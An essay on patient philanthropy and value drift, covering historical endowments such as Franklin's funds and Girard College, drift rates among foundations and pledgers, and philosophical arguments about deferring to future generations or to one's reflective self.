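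When the second century ended, the funds were worth about $4.5 million in Boston and $2 million in Philadelphia. *Benjamin Franklin's 'Penny Saved' Means Training Dollars for 2 Cities* (Woltman, 1990) gives $520,000 for Philadelphia, which is probably the city's share, since Franklin left about 26% of the final sum to each city and the rest to its state. *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reported that claimants argued over the money. Philadelphia's mayor at first proposed a party with Aretha Franklin, but a committee of Franklin scholars persuaded him to support training in trades and crafts, which was close to the original idea. The Franklin Institute's *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* records that $850,000 went to the science museum and helped pay for an IMAX theatre, among other things.

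The Ford Foundation lost its founding family's support much faster. Edsel Ford set it up in 1936 with $25,000 and a charter that allowed almost any scientific, educational or charitable work for the public welfare. His son Henry Ford II resigned from its board in December 1976, complaining that he could hardly find a trace of capitalism in what the foundation did, even though it was a product of capitalism. The charter did not mention capitalism, so the trustees had not broken it.

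John M. Olin, an American manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, wanted to avoid this outcome. He told the trustees of his foundation, which supported free-market and conservative ideas, to spend all its money within a generation of his death. Olin died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005 after giving away more than $370 million. Because it closed so soon, people who had known Olin could still run it, but its money didn't have two centuries to grow.

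Some donors' purposes remain in force until later generations refuse to tolerate them. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left most of his fortune to found Girard College, a school for poor white orphan boys. In 1957 the US Supreme Court held that the city board that ran the school could not exclude Black children. Pennsylvania's courts then appointed private trustees, who kept the restriction. A federal appeals court ruled against them as well, and the first Black pupils entered the school in 1968.

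Courts can also change a gift without striking down its terms. Under the cy-près doctrine (Norman French for "as near as possible"), a court may redirect a charitable gift if its purpose has become unlawful, impossible or impracticable. The Boston abolitionist Francis Jackson left money to turn public opinion against slavery, but the United States abolished slavery soon after his death. In 1867 a Massachusetts court directed the money to the education of freed slaves.

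Judges do not usually redirect a gift just because it could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares to help the needy of Marin County, one of the richest counties in California. The shares were worth roughly $10 million at her death and soon rose to more than $250 million. The foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, and in 1986 a court refused. This suits a founder who cares about Marin County in particular, but one who chose it only because it was familiar would have lost most of the benefit of what people learned later.

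Lawmakers have also been wary of funds that only grow. When the London banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left about £600,000 to accumulate until all his male descendants then living had died. Parliament restricted such schemes in 1800, partly because it feared how large the fortune might become. Lawsuits over the will went on until 1859, and their costs helped consume most of the expected growth.

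### How often purposes drift

For institutions, the most cited figure is Trammell's "very tentative" rate of half a percent a year for drift and expropriation together. He based it on a cursory look at foundations of the past thousand years that were set up to last and had fairly well-defined values, according to an interview quoted in *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*. The essay also cites an estimate that nations cease to exist at about the same rate. Nationwide expropriation is rarer. Of 23 major countries, only Russia and China had one between 1900 and 2018, which works out at less than 0.1% a year.

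An annual loss rate of 0.5% may be too low. Failed foundations leave fewer records than successful ones, so a quick survey will tend to miss them. People also disagree about how far the record applies to new funds. One participant in the discussion *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* argues that even if a vast number of waqfs, the perpetual endowments of Islamic law, have failed, a new one might still have a reasonable chance of lasting a thousand years. That is possible, but a founder who relies on it needs to say what the new fund will do differently. The expected multiple after 200 years falls from about 6,300 at a loss rate of 0.5% to 39 at 3%.

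Individual donors seem to drift much faster. The 2020 essay estimates the rate at about 10% a year, based on surveys of effective altruists and one person's poll of their contacts. The newest large dataset comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, found that 59.4% of pledgers record a donation in their first year, and that this share then falls towards a floor of 27.8%. The gap between the share and the floor shrinks by 48% each year, which leaves about 44% recording donations after one year and 29% after five. Those who keep recording donations give about as much as before, around $8,500 a year on average.

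The share of donors still giving falls by an average of about 13% a year between the first year and five years later, and hardly falls after that. A constant rate of 10% a year would therefore mislead anyone planning over decades. It implies that only about 4% of donors are still giving after thirty years, whereas in Whitfield's model nearly half of those who record a donation in the first year would still be doing so. However, the data cover only ten years, and the share could start falling again later.

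These figures measure value drift only indirectly. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* notes that pledgers do not have to report what they give, though its surveys of those who had stopped recording found little sign that most were still donating. People may also stop giving because they lose a job or have children, even though their values are the same, and others may keep giving out of habit after their values have changed. The figures still suggest that someone who plans to give later should not keep the money in a personal account and rely on still wanting to give it, and institutions with a written purpose have a better record.

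The Patient Philanthropy Fund is one such institution for very long-term giving. According to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it began in 2021 with $1 million and the aim of safeguarding and improving the long-term future. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page now lists $3,249,320 in investments, which includes later donations. The fund makes one small grant a year to keep in practice. The most recent, in September 2025, was $5,393, less than 0.2% of the fund, to METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The fund plans to become an independent charity after ten years or when it reaches $100 million, so its purpose has hardly been tested. That purpose is also so broad that the fund's managers have to decide for themselves what a good future would be.

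### The objection to rule by the dead

Many writers have objected to endowments on principle. In his article on foundations for the French *Encyclopédie* (1757), the economist A. R. J. Turgot argued that founders cannot foresee what a later society will need and cannot pass on their enthusiasm to the people who will run their institutions. He wrote that if everyone who ever lived had kept a tomb, the living would have to plough up the tombs to grow food.

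In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, less than three months after Franklin signed his codicil, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to calculate that most of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that no generation had the authority to bind its successors for longer than that. He applied this to old gifts of land to churches, hospitals and colleges as well as to laws and public debts. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy those improvements may owe something in return.

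John Stuart Mill took a middle position. In *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), he argued that founders' wishes deserve respect for a limited period, but that the state may redirect old endowments because nobody can know what will be useful centuries later. In *Endowments* (1869), he defended such gifts as a way to support opinions and experiments that the majority would not pay for. This is the best argument for letting people with unusual values set money aside. It holds even if those people are wrong, because a society that allows only popular purposes will learn less about the others.

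In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis worried about a more complete kind of control, in which one generation learns to shape its descendants' minds as it pleases. He argued that each generation has power over those that follow it, and that descendants shaped this way would be weaker than any people before them, however good their technology, because someone else would have chosen what they wanted.

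Turgot's point about foresight applies less to a fund whose trustees can choose their own means. Jefferson's objection still applies, since the founder controls the purpose. One reply is that spending now also shapes posterity. A Victorian who built mission schools in 1880 influenced what the pupils and their children believed, and no court could later redirect that influence. Spending now often affects the same people earlier and less reversibly than a fund would, so an objection to power over posterity applies to spending as well as saving.

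Another reply is that a fund can restrict how its money is spent without controlling people. Nobody has to take a grant from the Victorian's trustees, and later people can argue against the mission, tax the fund or change the law. Lewis feared power over what people want, which a modest endowment does not have. But this reply gets weaker as the fund grows. If a fund came to own a tenth of a country's land, its purpose would govern the lives of many people, whatever they thought of it. A founder who is counting on the fund's share of the world economy growing sevenfold can't also say that it will leave everyone else free.

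A simple subjectivist need not accept that the dead have no right to set resources aside in this way, since under simple subjectivism a founder has reason to respect later people's freedom only if he or she cares about it. Most people do care to some extent. In practice, the living decide how much to allow, because they appoint the judges and trustees. The more a purpose offends the living, the less the founder can expect it to survive, so founders will have the most difficulty protecting the values that most need protection from later opinion.

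### Drafting a purpose

Anyone who sets up a fund has to decide how precisely to state its purpose. A broad purpose stays useful as circumstances change, but it lets trustees drift from the founder's intentions without breaking any rule. The Ford Foundation's charter was so broad that Henry Ford II could point to nothing in it when he disliked the results. A narrow purpose can become impractical, and a court or the trustees may then rewrite it. Franklin's instructions became hard to follow once few young married tradesmen wanted the loans.

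Founders can try to escape the dilemma by explaining their reasons. Franklin wrote that good apprentices were likely to make good citizens, and that loans from two friends had helped him set up as a printer. But these reasons can support different uses of the money. A loan to a medical student carries out his wishes if he mainly wanted to help young people start their working lives, but not if he cared about skilled manual trades and the kind of citizens they produced. The trustees can defend each move to a more general reading of the purpose, but after several moves the fund may support almost anything.

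A founder can also give trustees an incentive to keep to the purpose by providing that the money will pass to a rival charity if they abandon it. The rival then has a reason to watch them. Franklin used a mild version of this by providing that if either city refused the gift and its conditions, the other would receive both sums. Another approach is to choose trustees who share the aim and let them pick their own successors, as in MacAskill's chain of younger people. This passes on judgement that no deed could spell out, but a little of the original aim may be lost at each handover.

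A time limit is the most reliable device, but it gives up most of the growth. At a 5% return, a fund that must close after 25 years can grow to only about 3.4 times its original size. If there is also a 3% chance each year of losing the whole fund, the expected multiple is about 1.6. That may still be worth having if people will learn a lot about the cause within those 25 years. Founders who want the much larger multiples of a longer-lived fund have to trust people they will never meet.

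Terms strict enough to stop trustees from abandoning the founder's purpose will also stop them from correcting it, and no wording can solve this problem. Values may change because people become wiser, as EA Forum's *Value drift* notes. The founder will not be there to say which changes are learning and which are drift. A simple subjectivist can accept strict terms, but founders who suspect that their own aims may be mistaken have more to lose from them.

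## The realist case for deferring

Founders who suspect that their own aims are mistaken can let later people choose the aims as well as the means. Moral realists have a particular reason to consider this, because if some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, people can learn more about what is good, much as they have learned more about disease. The case for handing resources over to later people has five premises.

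| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Some things are better than others, whatever anyone's attitudes. | Moral realism |
| I want my resources to do what is best, even if that is not what I now value. | A claim about the donor's motives |
| Later people will probably know better than I do what is best. | Mostly empirical |
| They will act on what they know. | Empirical |
| Enough of what I leave will reach them. | Empirical |

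If all five are true, handing the money over to future agents will often do more good than spending it now or reserving it for present aims. But a realist is committed only to the first, and may think that nobody can discover the moral facts, or that people once knew more about them than they do now. In *Moral Knowledge*, reviewed by Phillips (2020), the philosopher Sarah McGrath adopts the working hypothesis that people can acquire moral knowledge in all the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, and can fail to keep it in all the same ways. If so, a society can lose a moral truth as it can lose a medical one, and a belief is not better just because people came to it later.

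McGrath also observes that many people now find it obvious that slavery is unjust, but countless people in the past who understood that claim perfectly well would have found it obviously false. If slavery was unjust all along, people can understand a moral question, feel certain of the answer and still be wrong. We may be making similar mistakes now.

The first premise is stronger than the argument needs. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that some philosophers who reject realism still think the answer to a moral question does not depend on whom you ask. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that anyone who acts at all is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, roughly the rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. If she is right, later people could discover that we had misunderstood our own commitments, so a donor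 who agreed with her could use the rest of the argument unchanged.

### The European of 1600

MacAskill supports the claim about later people's knowledge with an inductive argument. The influence of people comparable to us has increased over time, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. We should expect both to keep growing, so the people to whom we could pass resources will probably be more influential than we are.

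MacAskill's main example is a well-educated European in 1600. He thinks it fairly clear that we should want this person to pass money on to us instead of trying to do good with it directly. Nobody in 1600 knew that an asteroid or a supervolcano could wipe out humanity, and nobody could have prevented it. Scientific ignorance mattered more than this lack of opportunities, and MacAskill gives the most weight to the moral beliefs of the time, such as the acceptance of slavery and torture.

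MacAskill finds the same pattern over shorter periods, though less clearly. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s. Population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, became a serious field only after the philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. He doubts that anyone would reliably have put preventing human extinction ahead of other good causes without that work.

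We still have much to learn about morality. MacAskill says we have no good theory of how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, or of how to act when we are unsure which moral view is correct. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, because open and widespread disbelief in God is so recent. He concluded that it was not irrational to have high hopes for it. MacAskill agrees, and adds that if we are mistaken enough about morality, even our best-intended efforts may be doing harm.

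A fund set up in 1600 that kept its original purposes could still have used later scientific discoveries to pursue them. So only the moral gains since then favour letting later generations choose the fund's purposes, and we judge those gains by our own standards.

The example also shows how much a donor would have to accept. A pious European of 1600 would have been horrified to learn that we fund schools that teach no religion and let heretics preach. If MacAskill is right, that person should still have left us the money. Our successors may also use our money in ways that would horrify us, and our horror alone would not show that they were wrong.

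### What the realist adds to the calculation

MacAskill calculates that if you have a 60% chance of deciding rightly and a later person has an 80% chance, it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 units of value to pass your resources on to them. This works only if the same decision would be right for both of you. Realists can assume this because they think the same moral facts hold for everyone. For a simple subjectivist, the 80% may be only the later person's chance of doing what that person wants, and you cannot compare it directly with your own 60%.

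The calculation doesn't require the better-informed person to live later. MacAskill applies influentialness to particular people as well as to times, since a poor farmer in the Central African Republic may lack opportunities that others have in the same year. A realist who knows a living person with an 80% chance of deciding rightly should give that person the money today and avoid the risks of waiting. The case for deferring to later people depends on their knowing more than anyone the donor could consult now.

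### When to stop waiting

If later people always know more, it seems that every generation should pass its resources to the next and nobody should ever use them. MacAskill replies that learning will inevitably slow down, and may have been slowing for the past fifty years. Each successive generation also has less of the future left to influence. At some point, further delay will do more harm than good.

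Waiting leaves less of the future to influence, but this is a weak reason to stop soon. If civilisation lasts another million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of it. Most of the case for spending must rest on slower learning and other drawbacks of delay, such as the risk that the fund will not survive.

To see how these combine, suppose that the chance of deciding rightly is 60% today and can never exceed 90%, and that half the remaining gap closes every *H* years. Suppose too that waiting loses a constant share *c* of the value each year, after allowing for any investment growth. Spending after *t* years is then worth

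(0.9 − 0.3 × 2<sup>−*t*/*H*</sup>) × *e*<sup>−*ct*</sup>

The best time to spend is when another year's learning adds no more than another year's delay takes away.

| Value lost per year (*c*) | Best wait if *H* is 50 years | Best wait if *H* is 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 610 years | 77 years |
| 0.1% | 115 years | 28 years |
| 0.5% | 17 years | 16 years |
| 1% | None | 12 years |

The numbers are invented, but they show that MacAskill's reply is sound in principle, since even a donor who loses only a millionth of the value each year by waiting eventually spends. They also show how much the answer depends on the rate of loss. If learning is slow, a donor who loses 1% a year should spend at once, even though people a century later would decide better.

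Faster learning makes the long waits much shorter, because people sooner reach the point where little remains to learn. It can also justify a short wait by a donor who would otherwise spend immediately. These effects matter if Forethought is right that advanced AI will give society far more ability to reflect than it has had.

### Doubts about the trend

Apart from his objections to the definition of influentialness, Mogensen doubts that the history supports MacAskill's conclusion. An inductive argument needs a trend, but MacAskill mostly compares past dates with the present. He says little to show that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300, or that people in 1300 were more influential than the Romans. The evidence might show only that we are unusual. MacAskill's own argument from low priors would then count against it, since on that argument we should start by doubting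 that we are special.

MacAskill has a partial answer. He finds the case for passing resources to us weaker for people in 1970 than for people in 1600, which suggests that people in 1970 were already better placed. But comparing three past dates with the present is still thin evidence for a trend that is supposed to continue for centuries.

Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence should rise at all, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the reverse. MacAskill accepts that earlier people have more future lives to affect, but thinks this makes little difference, because even the first person who ever lived had only about twice as many lives ahead of them as the median person will have. But Mogensen's concern is that much of what past people could achieve came from shaping the opportunities, abilities and goals of the people who followed, and MacAskill can leave this out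 only by classing it as investment.

It is hard to say what counts as investment. MacAskill includes time spent recruiting more impartial altruists. But he also says that opportunities in 1600 were poor, except perhaps for shaping lasting values, for example through religious institutions, which implies that shaping values is direct spending. Mogensen sees no reason to treat these two activities differently. MacAskill also cannot define investment as using resources for the sake of the distant future, because longtermists would then be investing whenever they did what they think most important.

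A donor can avoid some of this trouble by asking whether the recipients would do more good with the money than the donor would. Answering that doesn't require classifying the options or finding a general trend in influentialness. Mogensen's difficult cases are still useful because they reveal an option missing from a simple choice between spending the money and handing it over. A donor can spend now on moral philosophy, or on protecting people who hold unpopular opinions, and so help later people judge better without telling them what to conclude. If moral knowledge grows only because someone pays for the inquiry, a realist who saves everything may leave later people with more money but less moral knowledge.

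### Taking someone's word about morality

Many people are uneasy about trusting someone else's judgement on a moral question. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, imagines that you are on your way to a boxing match when a friend tells you where the stadium is. You take her word for it, which seems fine. She then tells you that watching boxing is morally wrong. If you go back to your hotel solely because she said so, something seems amiss.

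In 2011 McGrath presented this unease about moral deference as a puzzle for realists. Deferring to someone on a moral question seems stranger than deferring to a geographer on geography. But if there are moral facts that are not obvious, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger. Relativists can explain the difference by denying that there are independent moral facts for an expert to report. If realists cannot explain it, the case for deferring to future agents may lose its first premise.

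The unease applies only to what philosophers call pure moral deference, in which the other person neither knows more about the non-moral facts nor thinks more clearly. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a teacher who is angry with a disruptive student and asks a colleague what grade the student's paper deserves. Nobody minds this, because the teacher knows what fairness requires and only fears being too harsh. It is also fine to ask a friend which charity saves the most lives per dollar.

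Deferring to later people will seldom be pure in this sense. A European of 1600 who let us decide what to do about witches would mainly have been deferring to us about whether witches can summon storms. But a persecutor of heretics might have known how they lived and what they believed, and still have thought that they deserved to burn. Letting us decide whether they deserved it would have been much closer to pure deference, and handing over differs most from reserving in such cases.

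The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that taking someone's word about morality deprives a person of moral understanding. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), a survey of the debate, describes this understanding as a set of abilities. People who understand why an act is wrong can, for example, explain why in their own words and reach the right conclusion about a similar case. They develop these abilities through practice and usually cannot get them from being told the answer. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so in Hills's terms the action is not morally worthy.

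Fletcher thinks this explains only part of the unease. People very rarely form moral beliefs purely on someone's word, and he doubts that they hold back out of concern for their own understanding. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead traces the suspicion to the oddness of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to answer than you are. If that is correct, the unease gives realists no reason to distrust later people who are better placed, but realists do have to show that later people are better placed.

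In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch defends deference by arguing that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong. If an expert is less likely to be mistaken than we are, deferring to that expert may be admirable and even required. MacAskill's reasoning about the 60% and 80% chances is similar, but it concerns lost value rather than the risk of wrongdoing. Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about deferring. He attributes this to our moral emotions, which attach to particular good and bad things rather than to goodness as such.

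Hills and Enoch disagree less than this suggests. Hills grants that trusting moral testimony is sometimes acceptable, though less than ideal, and that some people do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he cannot see why. Donors who compare themselves with the European of 1600 have some reason to think they are in Peter's position.

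### Whether funding later judgement has the same cost

Handing over money differs from accepting testimony because the donor need not adopt any belief. The recipients, who may not be born yet, have told the donor nothing. When they spend the money, they can act on reasons they understand, so Hills's worry does not apply to them. It applies more to reserving, because trustees who must follow an old deed, whether or not they see its point, are much like the shopkeeper who gives correct change because someone said to.

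A donor who defers does lose something. McGrath (2023) describes an ideal of doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and says that people cannot meet it through moral deference, even when deference gives them knowledge. A donor who does not know how later people will use the money cannot meet this ideal for those uses. But the donor can understand and explain why it is right to let better judges decide, and handing over the money does not stop anyone from thinking further about what is good. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) similarly distinguishes refusing to settle for mere moral knowledge from refusing to accept testimony at all.

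If moral understanding comes from practice, deferring would slow its growth much more if everyone did it. A generation that saved all its resources for wiser successors would make fewer moral decisions and see the results of fewer attempts to do good. Its successors would then have less experience to learn from and might not be wiser after all. One donor who hands over a fortune while others keep acting has little effect on how much is learned. The realist case is therefore stronger as advice to one person than as a policy for a whole society.

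Donors also have to choose whom to trust. McGrath notes that judging how reliable other people are on moral questions typically takes substantive moral reasoning of one's own. A donor cannot check the moral judgement of people who do not exist yet in the way one can check a geographer's claims against a map. The most a donor can do is pick an institution or a line of heirs that seems likely to judge well, and that choice will reflect the donor's present values. A persecutor in 1600 who looked for heirs of sound moral judgement would probably have chosen other persecutors. Leaving the money to everyone alive in 2000 would have avoided this problem but would have meant trusting people whom nobody had chosen for their wisdom.

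### Knowing what is good without pursuing it

Even if later people discover the moral truth, they may not act on it. Forethought argues that if realism is true, the correct moral view would probably strike most people as very weird and even alien. Realists think moral truth does not depend on what anyone wants, so it may not resemble what people want. Forethought therefore expects future people to be more likely to agree about ethics if realism is true, but less likely to be motivated by what they agree on.

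How future people might fail to act on the moral truth depends on the link between moral belief and motivation. Internalists think that anyone who believes an act is wrong is, other things being equal, at least somewhat more averse to doing it. On that view, learning the truth would give people some motivation to act on it, so they might prefer not to learn it. Forethought suggests that people may be reluctant to be lectured about their duty to give to charity for a similar reason. Externalists think that a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal. If they are right, future people might know exactly what is best and still not do it, just as many people now accept that they ought to give to charity but don't.

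People can also reject better judgement when it is offered. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money differently, perhaps because they could no longer justify putting their partner's interests above anyone else's. Few people would change the present for that reason. Good arguments may also fail to persuade people if they start too far from what those people believe. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

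Learning moral truths from experts may widen the gap between moral knowledge and motivation. Hills discusses the philosopher Robert Howell's point that someone may learn from a person they trust that they should give generously to the needy, yet not be moved to give. Hills replies that people who reach the same conclusion by intuition may not care much about it either, and that trusting a reliable person can be a first step towards caring. But if most future people get their moral knowledge second-hand, a donor cannot assume they will be motivated to act on it.

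The problem is less serious for a donor than for someone who hopes that society as a whole will do what is best, because the donor needs only the recipients to care about it. A deed can instruct trustees to find out what is best and do it, and the trustees can look for successors who want the same. This is a form of deferring, because the founder does not fix the aim. But like other broad purposes, this one can drift, and trustees who have stopped caring about what is best can easily claim that they are still pursuing it.

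Fairly small doubts of this kind can reverse the result of MacAskill's calculation. Suppose that 80% is only the chance that later people will know the right use for the money. Let *a* be the chance that they act on what they know, and *s* the amount that reaches them for each unit left to them. Handing over the money is worth 0.8 × *a* × *s*, against 0.6 for spending it now. If *a* and *s* are both 0.9, handing it over is slightly better, at about 0.65, but if *a* falls to 0.8, it is slightly worse, at about 0.58.

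Investment growth can raise *s* well above 1, but it helps a reserved fund just as much. A realist therefore has reason to hand the money over rather than reserve it only if the recipients' aims are better than the donor's. That requires people to be able to discover moral truths and hold on to them, and the particular recipients to have done so and to care about what they found. A realist who doubts any of this can keep the money for present aims without contradiction.

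## Deferring to what reflection would endorse

A person who rejects moral realism can still suspect that their own aims are mistaken. Idealising subjectivists explain how. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith states their view roughly as follows, where *A* is an agent and *P* is some process that improves *A*'s thinking:

*X* is good relative to *A* if, and because, *A* would favour *X* after *P*.

A realist may agree that a fully informed person would favour what is good, but only because full information includes the facts about value. The idealising subjectivist thinks there are no such facts to find, and that *X* is good relative to *A* only because *A* would end up favouring it.

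Carlsmith gives several examples of the mistakes this allows. Alfred takes his new puppy to the park to make it happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Even a simple subjectivist can say Alfred has gone wrong, because he is failing to get what he wants. Denny can spend $10,000 on a grand piano or give it to a malaria charity, which he knows would probably save several lives. He leans towards the piano, but would give the money away if he vividly imagined what saving those lives means. Denny has his facts right and now wants the piano, so only the idealising subjectivist can say he is making a mistake.

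Denny's values are still his own, because he falls short of a standard set by his own reflection. If his neighbour would still choose a piano after imagining the same lives just as vividly, the neighbour is not making a mistake.

### A reason to study and take advice

If what matters to me is what I would want after reflection, I have a reason to reflect before I act. Suppose a Victorian thinks there is a 60% chance that she would favour missions after reflection and a 40% chance that she would favour hospitals. If funding the aim she would favour is worth 1 and funding the other is worth 0, funding missions today has an expected value of 0.6. If a year's study would give her a 90% chance of choosing correctly, it is worth losing up to a third of her money to get it, since two-thirds of 0.9 is 0.6. The two chances are comparable because both are chances of choosing the aim she would favour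 after reflection.

She also has a reason to take advice. A realist would seek it from whoever is closest to the moral truth, but she should choose people who can help her predict her own conclusions, such as a missionary who can describe the work or a sister who knows what has disappointed her before. A cleverer stranger who starts from different concerns may be less useful.

Lukas Gloor adds in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* that this strategy suits people who are unsure whether moral realism is true. Careful reflection is probably their best chance of finding moral facts if there are any, and if there are none, they still learn something they care about.

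### Which process of reflection?

Carlsmith is drawn to idealising subjectivism but doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a robot with the goal of making paperclips written into its memory. We could give the robot any amount of knowledge and check that its goal had stayed the same. People have no such written goal, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs. We therefore can't require *P* to leave a person's values unchanged, since *P* determines what those values are. We can't require it to lead to the truth either, because on this view there is no independent truth about value.

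It is then hard to tell insight from manipulation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her an egoist too. Before reading it she would call the change brainwashing, and afterwards she would call it an insight. One possible test is to distrust any persuasion that would have worked whatever its message. But people who love their home town would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of us think that discredits the attachment. The novel might even pass the test, if it persuades people only through what it says.

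Even without manipulation, the result of reflection may depend on the order in which a person reads books, meets people and has experiences. The Victorian's calculation, however, assumed that reflection would give one answer. If one course of study would lead her to missions and another, equally careful, to hospitals, more study can't raise her chance of being right, because there isn't yet a single right answer.

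Carlsmith asks what could determine which process of reflection is correct. Facts about the world are one candidate, but a person with full information would still have to choose between conflicting desires. Subjectivists usually accept David Hume's point that facts alone cannot determine what we should want for its own sake. If that is true of the facts we know now, it would still be true if we knew all of them.

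It seems more natural for a subjectivist to use whatever process of reflection the person now prefers. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. This answer also gives some preferences an unexplained priority over others. In another of Carlsmith's cases, Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Both are desires, and it is unclear why the second should take priority. The answer also implies that nobody could be wrong about how to reflect, although people do reject a method when they find it would make them lose something they cherish.

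Choosing a process of reflection by what the person would prefer after reflection is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best system. Some processes would at least lead the person to approve of them, but this standard is too easy to meet, since someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would be grateful for the brainwashing.

Reflection might also produce someone the original person hardly recognises. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to build tiny mirror-like machines that scatter light in complicated patterns, for reasons no human could understand. This galactic self compares the result to happiness but thinks the result is probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, which his galactic self tells him would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell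 whether this self has seen something precious or has become an alien. Forethought suspects that many people would regard their own idealised selves in this way and ignore their advice.

Carlsmith thinks most reasonable reflection processes might still agree, and that even partial agreement would be useful. Perhaps none of the people you could plausibly become would want to spend your money on torturing cats. Torturing cats would then be a mistake for you, even if those people disagreed about almost everything else.

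### Small steps

Reflection can have authority even if no ideal end point exists. A tired person can sleep before deciding. Someone who has heard one side of an argument can listen to the other, or talk to the people the decision will affect. People already trust their own judgment more after such steps, and can then decide which step to take next.

Carlsmith thinks it is reasonable to defer to reflection of this kind. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that is barely cleverer than he is but can go anywhere and see what his actions do to other people. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He trusts the ghost less as he imagines it modifying itself, building a civilisation of copies and growing harder to understand.

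In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) defines the "distance" of a wish as roughly how hard it would be to explain to your present self. This distance grows as the ghost changes. You would readily accept a short-distance wish once you heard the explanation, but you would find a long-distance wish incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks it should be easier for very distant selves to forbid things than to demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that your distant self would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons you cannot understand. This may be a poor reason to fill your life with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Similarly, a donor who cannot understand what they might eventually want has more reason to keep options open than to fund something that seems pointless now.

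Small steps can still add up to a large change. Suppose your original self, given a full explanation, would have a 99% chance of accepting each step. If the chances are independent, the chance of accepting all of a hundred steps is only about 37%. Reflection therefore loses authority gradually, and people may reasonably disagree about how far to follow it.

### A proof that refining one's values pays

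*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies one kind of small step with a provable benefit, which it calls value refinement. An agent refines its values by dividing a broad option into more specific ones and working out how much it values each. For example, a Victorian who plans to "fund missions" might notice that some missions teach children to read and others only preach.

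Call the broad option *A* and its current value *U*<sub>0</sub>(*A*). After thinking, she will give its two versions the values *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub>. If she chose *A* without distinguishing them, she would get the first version with probability *q* and the second with probability 1 − *q*. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions:

- *U*<sub>0</sub>(*A*) equals the expected value of *qu*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*<sub>2</sub>. In other words, she doesn't expect more thought to make the broad option look better or worse on average.
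- There is some chance that *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> will differ.

They prove that if *A* is one of her best current options and thinking requires no sacrifice, refining it strictly raises the expected value of her best option. This follows because the larger of two numbers is never less than their weighted average, and is greater whenever they differ. For example, suppose she values funding missions at 10 and *q* is one half. She thinks it equally likely that she will come to value teaching missions at 14 and preaching missions at 6, or the reverse. The average is 10 either way, but after thinking she can choose the version worth 14, so she expects to gain 4.

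It is a large assumption that thinking costs nothing, and London and Mohseni also consider a fixed cost for each refinement, with expected gains that shrink towards zero. The agent should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the cost. If successive refinements add 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 and each costs 0.8, she should make three, for a net gain of 4.6. If each costs 5, she should act on her unrefined values at once.

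London and Mohseni sum up their advice as "refine, then maximize", but this applies only when the expected benefits of further thinking outweigh its downsides. They leave downsides that vary unpredictably for later work. For a donor, these include opportunities that disappear while the donor is thinking, which are hard to predict.

The proof also does not cover Carlsmith's case. London and Mohseni model people who specify more precisely what they are already committed to, and they set aside experiences that transform a person's preferences. Carlsmith's altruist expects to value charity less after reading the novel, which violates the first assumption.

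London and Mohseni also show that reflection can help people with different values cooperate. They imagine an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange, so that whatever one gains the other seems to lose. Then the two realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can have what they want. London and Mohseni prove that, in a model of bargaining between two people who start in the same position, both can expect to gain from refinement if their priorities might differ, and the expected gains are larger when their priorities tend to differ more. Reflection can therefore reduce what people lose by disagreeing without making their values more alike.

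### When to stop and commit

The stopping rule assumes that a person knows how much more thought is likely to be worth. Gloor argues that people may also reasonably commit to a moral view while expecting that more reflection could change it. He describes a spectrum of ways to reflect, from an open-minded extreme, where people learn as much as they can and put off forming convictions, to a conservative one, where they protect the convictions they already have. He thinks either extreme is unwise for most people, and no single point between them is right for everyone.

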